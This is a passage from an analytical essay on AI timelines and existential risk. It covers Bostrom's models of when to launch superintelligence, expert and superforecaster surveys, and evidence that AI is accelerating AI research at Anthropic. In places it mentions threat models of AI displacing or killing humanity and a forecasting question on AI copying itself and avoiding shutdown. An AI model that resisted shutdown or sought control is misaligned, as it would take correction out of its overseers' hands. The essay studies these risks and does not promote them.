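Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The condition for the best date is almost the same as in the survival formula, with the ordinary death rate in place of the outside risk. An average of 40 remaining years means a death rate of 2.5% a year. In the example where AI risk starts at 30%, no delay helps if *r* is above 2.1%. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether the world should wait 55 years or not at all. This could happen if one wants humanity to survive, and is willing to let everyone now alive die of old age if that makes survival more likely, while the other wants people now alive to live as long as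 possible.

In Bostrom's basic model, delaying launch is sometimes best. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. Launching early is best when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

In Bostrom's later models, the best time to launch superintelligence depends heavily on what people value. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year. In the basic model, it is best to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each successive year of their future, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately. And if extra years of life matter less to people the more of them they already have, it is best to wait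 about four years.

In another model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it, so the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and then 25% a year for the next year. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan in this model is to pause for about 16 months once AGI exists. If developers can also make AGI arrive earlier, doing so is sometimes best, because the faster safety research then starts sooner.

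Slower development would harm people now alive much less if they were dying more slowly. If doctors were confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, most people could expect to survive a 50-year wait, and might be wise to prefer one. Even now, the best launch date isn't the same for everyone. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

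In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. A person who cares about them, as he does, would not accept its answer. He also doubts that people have the preferences Bostrom's models assume. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. His third objection, which does not depend on what such a survey would find, is that nobody should risk everyone's life without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

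When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about preferences. People want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom replied that caring about one's children favours a later date, but caring about one's parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that accounting for people's wish for the world not to end would require the analysis of existential risk he had left out of the paper. He also said he wouldn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more complex view.

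Another critic, habryka, accepted that working out what such a standpoint implies can be useful, but thought this one an exceptionally weak starting point and less interesting than most other ethical frameworks. He argued that it would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. He also objected that the paper states some conclusions, including the comparison with surgery, without repeating that they hold only from this standpoint. Bostrom pointed to the subtitle, which says that the paper concerns existing people. He also argued that governments spend far more on the current population than on future ones. A commenter on the same side cited a survey in which people who were asked about human extinction in the simplest terms did not find it uniquely bad. But people can care less about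 future generations without disregarding them entirely, and even a modest concern for them would justify a longer wait than Bostrom's models recommend.

Other commenters questioned the list of possible outcomes. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch kills everyone, but one commenter thought it could be worse, for example if a small group controlled the AI and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are at all likely, launching early is less attractive even to someone who counts only people now alive.

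Another commenter proposed cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope that future medicine can revive them, to give people alive today a chance of a much longer life without risking everyone else's. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or, better, in longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer for AI, though he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He added that if people were safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, even a view that counts only people alive today would favour much slower and more cautious AI development.

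## Do people who expect faster progress also expect more danger?

If less time to prepare means more danger, people who expect powerful AI soonest should also be the most worried. The best test would be to correlate the date each person expects with their estimate of the risk. Most of the evidence is weaker because it compares averages across groups or successive surveys.

### What AI researchers prefer and expect

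*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It asked which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a careful developer would fall behind.

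| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly more people preferred faster progress (38%) than slower (35%). These answers show what people want, so they tell us little about whether people who expect faster progress also expect more danger. They do bear on the claim that slower progress is safer. If most researchers had thought slower progress much safer, and had cared mainly about safety, many more should have preferred it. But optimism about humanity's future also depends on cures and wealth, so a respondent could have thought faster progress riskier and still preferred it. About 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, twice the share that wanted slower AI progress.

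The survey also asked how badly AI might turn out and when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts had asked researchers the same questions in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | 2060 | 2047 |
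| Chance of explosive technological progress within two years of it (median) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that its long-run effect is extremely bad, such as extinction (mean) | 14% | 9% |
| The same (median) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment (mean) | 15.7% | 16.2% |

The expected date moved 13 years closer, but estimates of danger stayed about the same or fell. If an earlier arrival is riskier, those estimates should have risen, unless respondents also came to see less danger at any given date. They may have, because by late 2023 governments had begun to work on regulation and thousands of people had signed open letters about AI safety.

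In the six years before that, researchers as a group became less hopeful but barely shortened their timelines. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date moved only from 2061 to 2060, while the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, according to the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). When their timelines later shortened more, researchers did not become more worried.

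Averages can hide a link between individual answers, since different people replied each time. The paper's main results do not include a correlation between respondents' dates and their own estimates of the risk. Such a correlation would also be hard to measure well, because small changes in wording moved the dates a great deal. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely, the answers averaged 17 years away. When it asked other respondents how likely such intelligence would be by certain years, their answers implied 34 years. Asking about the automation of every *occupation*, instead of every task, moved the date from 2047 to 2116. These shifts make it hard to sort respondents by how fast they expect progress to be, and sorting errors would make a real link look weaker than it is.

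### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results and a follow-up project.

The group that expected faster progress was also the more worried. The median AI expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster expected the medal in 2035 and put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. (*Has the pace of AI progress been overestimated?* looks at how accurate such dates proved.)

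But five years is a small difference next to an eightfold difference in risk, and the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI. The experts also saw more danger than the superforecasters did from nuclear weapons and biological threats, though the gap was smaller. Expectations about the speed of AI can hardly explain this difference. Two medians also can't show whether the people with the shortest timelines in each group were the most worried.

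### How much of the gap is about timing

The institute ran the follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants who worked on AI safety or knew AI well. Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated online, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

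Both groups' estimates changed little. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because the release of GPT-4, a striking advance in AI, had led policymakers and the public to start taking the risk seriously.

The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its figure here gives the risk if such AI arrives, which is roughly 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics. The gap is about as wide as before, so disagreement about whether such AI will arrive by 2100 cannot explain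 it. The groups could still expect different dates within the century.

They disagreed sharply about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Every skeptic gave such growth a lower probability than every concerned participant did. The two groups differed much more about takeoff and diffusion than about arrival. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks to still need people and robotics to progress slowly, and they thought companies might never deploy powerful systems widely.

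Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

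(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) One reason the groups nearly agree in the last row is that the list includes milder harms. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the skeptics', but for the longer list of outcomes by the same date it was only about five times as high. The other reason is timing, since the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points before 2100 to 10 points over the thousand years. On this rough measure, about three-fifths of the gap concerns when the harm comes rather than whether it does. With 11 people in each group, that fraction could easily be quite different in another sample.

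Some skeptics, who appear under invented names, said their low risk estimates depended on the 2100 deadline. James told a concerned participant that his view of the risk "would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake thought people could probably build an AI capable of creating extinction-level technology some day, but probably not in the next 77 years. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, which would fit among the concerned group's estimates, but he did not think superintelligence was inevitable by 2100.

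Progress in the next few years explained much less. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030, and tested the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 points by only 1.2 points on average. Whether AI would noticeably raise American economic growth by 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group. (*How much of the pessimism would go if the pace had been overestimated?* returns to forecasts that depend on such events.)

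Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: timelines, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They do not estimate how much each contributes. Of the other three, society's response is the most likely to depend on timelines. An AI's goals and its ability to kill everyone are partly separate from the speed of progress, so a skeptic who accepted the concerned group's timelines could still think catastrophe unlikely.

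### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the survey's demanding definition of AGI, superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do, as they did in 2022 when forecasting the mathematics medal. If expected speed were the main reason for superforecasters' lower estimates of risk, those estimates should by now have moved closer to the experts'.

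The same survey asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Comparing each panellist's answer with their own timeline would be a more direct test than comparing groups, though a good or bad effect on one country is very different from existential catastrophe.

A correlation between experts' worry and their median dates for AGI would miss some of what they expect. Disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the rest is each expert's own uncertainty. An expert whose median date is 2050 may see a real chance of AGI as early as 2032, and that chance could account for much of their worry.

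The panel also answered a question about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to actual progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the answers as plain probabilities, but the institute changed the wording after a critic objected. Because the experts were forecasting their colleagues' opinions, their answers are only an indirect sign of how fast they themselves think AI will advance.

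### A general factor of doom

A strong correlation between short timelines and high risk could come from general pessimism rather than from reasoning about preparation. Jeffrey Heninger's essay *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022) suggests that people may have a general sense of how doomed the world is and let it shape their answers to separate questions, such as when AGI will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. Their answers would then cluster more than the evidence warrants. Someone who already felt gloomy would lean towards the gloomier answer each time, and would seem to have several independent reasons for pessimism even though the answers all reflected the same feeling.

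One person replied that views on timelines, takeoff and risk *should* be strongly correlated, because all three depend on how AI develops, and was surprised that they were not more so. If AGI needs an enormous amount of training, it will come later and developers will approach it gradually. If it needs much less, it will come sooner and more suddenly, which raises the risk. A forecaster who holds either view consistently will give linked answers without any bias. But the same model of AI development also includes an opposite effect, because in a slow takeoff AI systems short of AGI already speed up research, which brings AGI forward.

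Another commenter accepted part of this. Someone who believes that ordinary AI research will run into AGI by default, with little warning, has good reason to be gloomy about timelines, takeoff, alignment and international coordination all at once. But that belief doesn't explain some other opinions that pessimists tend to share:

- no warning accident would change anyone's behaviour for the better
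- someone will pour resources into AGI even against serious efforts to stop them
- narrower AI systems hardly matter to the outcome
- the cost of computing will keep falling at about its present rate

The defender of strong correlations agreed that these four should be only mildly related to views on timelines and takeoff. If a survey found that people's answers on them correlated strongly with their timelines, that would be good evidence for Heninger's suspicion.

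AI Impacts' surveys allow a much rougher test. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. If a general sense of doom had driven that change, other answers should have become gloomier too. But the median chance of explosive progress within two years stayed at 20%. Respondents still gave about even odds that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI makes technology advance more than ten times faster, was broadly correct. This is only weak evidence against a strong general factor among ordinary AI researchers, because a trait that makes some researchers gloomier than others need not drive changes in the average. The factor could also be stronger among people who discuss AI risk with one another every day.

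The 2022 tournament gives Heninger's side some support. The experts' higher estimates for nuclear and biological extinction could come from a general tendency to see more danger or from knowing more about the subjects, and group medians can't separate the two.

### People who break the pattern

Some people expect fast progress and little danger. In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptic Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. The median was 20% among the concerned and 5% among the skeptics. Yet Flint put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.1%, and would have kept that figure whether or not the robot appeared. Flint explained this by asking why an advanced AI would bother to kill people who no longer mattered to it.

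Pascal, from the concerned group, is a milder exception. Pascal saw a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write and release software that was better at writing AI software. The group's median was 10%. But Pascal's estimate of existential risk was 9%, about a third of the group's starting median of 25%. Predicting these two participants' fears from their expectations of progress would have produced estimates that were far too high. The people Cotra describes, who expect AGI soon but think it will speed up research only modestly, are similar.

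People who expect both slow progress and great danger are less visible in surveys, because a question about 2100 leaves out most of the danger they see. The skeptics are the best example. As a group, they did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, but they saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years. Several objected to the label "skeptic" or called a 1% risk of extinction very high. Someone who thinks, like Soares, that alignment may need several generations of researchers could also hold both views, since even AGI in 2050 would come too early.

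People also disagree about whether fast progress would be dangerous. Of the 22 participants in the collaboration, ten thought that explosive economic growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The eight tended to reason that such growth would require AI that people could control.

### What a correlation can't show

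Part of the link between short timelines and high risk estimates is arithmetic. Suppose two forecasters both think that powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives, but one sees a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100 and the other a 10% chance. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 are then 18% and 2%. The first estimate is nine times the second, although neither forecaster believes that extra years would make AI safer. The tournament and the main question in the collaboration both used the 2100 deadline, so this effect may explain some of the gap between their groups.

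Questions without a deadline avoid the problem. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was ever to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and others how likely it was to do so within 100 years. The mean answers were 16.2% and 14.4%, and both medians were 5%. These researchers, unlike the skeptics, seem to expect nearly all the danger within the next century. A correlation between their timelines and their answers to the question without a deadline would be much more informative.

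The choice of participants can also create or exaggerate a link. The institute chose skeptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Leaving out people in the middle makes any differences between the groups, including in their timelines, look more typical than they are. The concerned participants came largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work that also paid for the project. AI Impacts had a far broader sample and avoided describing the survey's content in detail in its invitations. It found no sign of a large bias, but 85% of the people it contacted did not take part.

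People who know each other may also form their views on speed and danger together. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The concerned group gave similar weight to whether well-known alignment researchers would, but seven of the nine skeptics who considered that question said it would not affect their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only on good evidence. That is sensible, but it means that 11 people who trust the same few experts don't provide 11 independent observations of a link between speed and danger.

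The direction of causation is also uncertain. Expecting AI soon may make people worry, but worry may also lead them to follow advances in AI more closely and so expect it sooner. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

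A person's broader outlook could produce both opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues observed that skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Someone who assumes that change is slow will expect advanced AI to arrive later and sudden disaster to be less likely, even if they have never considered whether extra time makes AI safer.

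## Has the pace of AI progress been overestimated?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and often overestimated how much it would help people with their work. How soon superintelligence could arrive depends more directly on the speed of AI research. Outsiders had little evidence about that speed until the autumn of 2026, and the evidence AI companies have released since then is mixed.

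### Forecasts that have come due

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, five years before the median expert in the 2022 tournament had expected and ten years before the median superforecaster had. Scores on other tests also rose quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since January.

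Experts, by contrast, overestimated how useful AI would be to programmers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. With AI, the tasks took 19% *longer*. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The trial was small and its tools are long out of date, but it gives good reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

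*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred at first. In it, AI takes over AI research and is superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project later graded its predictions and found that real progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. At those rates, the world would reach the scenario's end-of-2027 stage in mid-2029 or late 2028, respectively. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, moved their dates for general AI later between 2025 and 2026. The change shows that many of them came to think their earlier dates were too early, though it doesn't prove those dates wrong, since general AI has not arrived.

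Some forecasts of a slowdown also look doubtful. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do the longest tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing spending. That could still happen, but the evidence from Anthropic so far suggests the reverse.

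AI progress can accelerate without AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026, and the cause was reasoning models, which came from a new training method that people had invented.

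### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, records of how much code people were writing, and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

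Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index, a version of one that Epoch AI publishes. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, judges overall that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

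The estimated speed-up has grown as Anthropic has added newer models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's own documents put it at 1.5 or more with Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 by including three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses METR's uncertainty about that number. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

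The public evidence for AI's share of the acceleration is thin. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviews it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). The acceleration began at about the time Anthropic's AI, Claude, became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher said the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain can differ from the whole company's.

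METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might stop progress in the next 12 months, and found no sign of a serious shortage. METR is not confident about this, because its view changed several times as more information came in.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, which they do. Researchers at both organizations are also unsure how to interpret much of the removed material.

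Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what is causing the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk showing others how to go faster. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls it irresponsible for a company that expects such a speed-up to withhold the data. Both positions have merit, because publishing the missing evidence could make the problem worse if it explains how to speed up AI research, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

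Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Its public risk report in August said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, found a factor of 1.97 using Anthropic's private numbers, Rodriguez reports. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

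Anthropic first said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company says in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Other readings of the same line

Toby Ord makes the most specific objection to the figure of 1.9. Mythos, one of the models on Anthropic's chart, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates from the test scores that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's earlier data fit his estimate fairly well. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it.

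The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one that Anthropic left in. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the figure more seriously. It also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and different sets of tests and models, and almost every version gave a factor of about two. Outsiders still cannot tell from this whether Ord's number or METR's is right. If Ord is right and AI's share is still 80%, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. But Greenblatt has accepted METR's conclusion and says he was seriously wrong.

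Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, and Naam thinks much of it came from closing the gap with the leaders. METR agrees this is possible, but adds that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. It also says that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later year look fast. OpenAI's figures from the same month show only a small rise in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him.

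Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to Anthropic's faster growth in spending and other resources, though they don't settle what share AI contributed. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in *training* compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR answers that rapid hiring or a large amount of new data could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Part of the disagreement may be about labels, since METR counts the money spent on running AI agents as automation even though it is also a company expense.

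Forecasts depend on what caused the speed-up. A company can't double its spending every few months for long, so a speed-up that comes from money should fade. One that comes from AI could keep building, because better AI does more of the research. Rodriguez describes what would happen if two years' worth of progress, which has just taken one year, next took six months, then three, then six weeks. However many steps followed, they would all fit into the 12 months after October 2026. In practice some shortage would end the series, but nobody knows which one or how soon.

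### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies that the researchers themselves have sped up by much more, as Ajeya Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its full version.

AI improves for two reasons, more computing power for training and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose that computing power used to supply a fraction *c* of progress. For progress as a whole to double, methods must improve faster by a factor of:

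m = (2 − c)/(1 − c)

That is 2.5 if *c* is a third and 3 if *c* is a half, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same experimental computing power then takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people make them faster, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times the original amount. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world.

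She notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's own figure of 12. But both estimates are weak even though they agree, and the agreement depends heavily on the square-root rule. Other evidence suggests smaller gains for most people. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI and found that they typically thought it made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as effective if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's staff may well gain more than other people, since they have better models, but a true figure of ten would still be remarkable.

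### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

On 10 November, the *AI 2027* group published a revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which it defines as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

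In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down a great deal. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. *How much of the pessimism would go if the pace had been overestimated?* covers how such changes affect estimates of risk.

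The speed-up surprised them. They take METR's report to mean that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The speed-up also put reality about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which had been too fast in other respects.

They then estimated the new date in several ways.

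| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point of ability brings | July or December 2027 |
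| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that show a speed-up of 1.7 now | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data or its staff's self-reports, so an error in one of these would change the dates in several rows. The date in the last row is also very sensitive to assumptions, and becomes later if we add the assumption that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May. However, several of the methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

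A forecaster whose model gave an event less than a 4% chance should also ask how likely the report of it is to be mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would have reported what it did 80% of the time if AI really were causing such a speed-up, and 10% of the time if it were not. A forecaster who began at 4% should then move to 25%. If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the forecaster should move to about 63%. Filtering the model, by contrast, treats the speed-up of 1.7 as a fact. The authors had reasons beyond the model for their final forecasts, and a model that needs this much correction may deserve little weight. They wrote quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

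### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam thinks the forecasters are studying the wrong evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly data from January to July on how often its AI succeeded at its researchers' tasks. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI added more months and more detail. From these data, Naam calculates that the AI's success rate drops below 80% when tasks are longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google DeepMind.

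He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or badly explained tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Estimates for the same success rate based on test scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his figures. *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100.

Some of that gap was predictable. METR timed its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four to explain. The measured horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

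At tenfold growth a year, AI would close a 33-fold gap in level in about 18 months, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam bases this on the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks, which grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. If growth stays that slow, AI that can do months of research alone will arrive much later than 2027.

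This pattern may not continue, and the data could understate improvement. People tend to give an assistant harder work as it gets better, so its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises. A researcher who used to ask for a short script may now ask for an experiment, and may explain it less carefully. Naam corrects for impossible tasks, but gradual changes in what people ask for are harder to correct for. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. Even so, these are records of real work at two leading companies, and anyone who expects full automation within a year should be able to explain why the numbers are so low.

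### Fast on tests, slow at work

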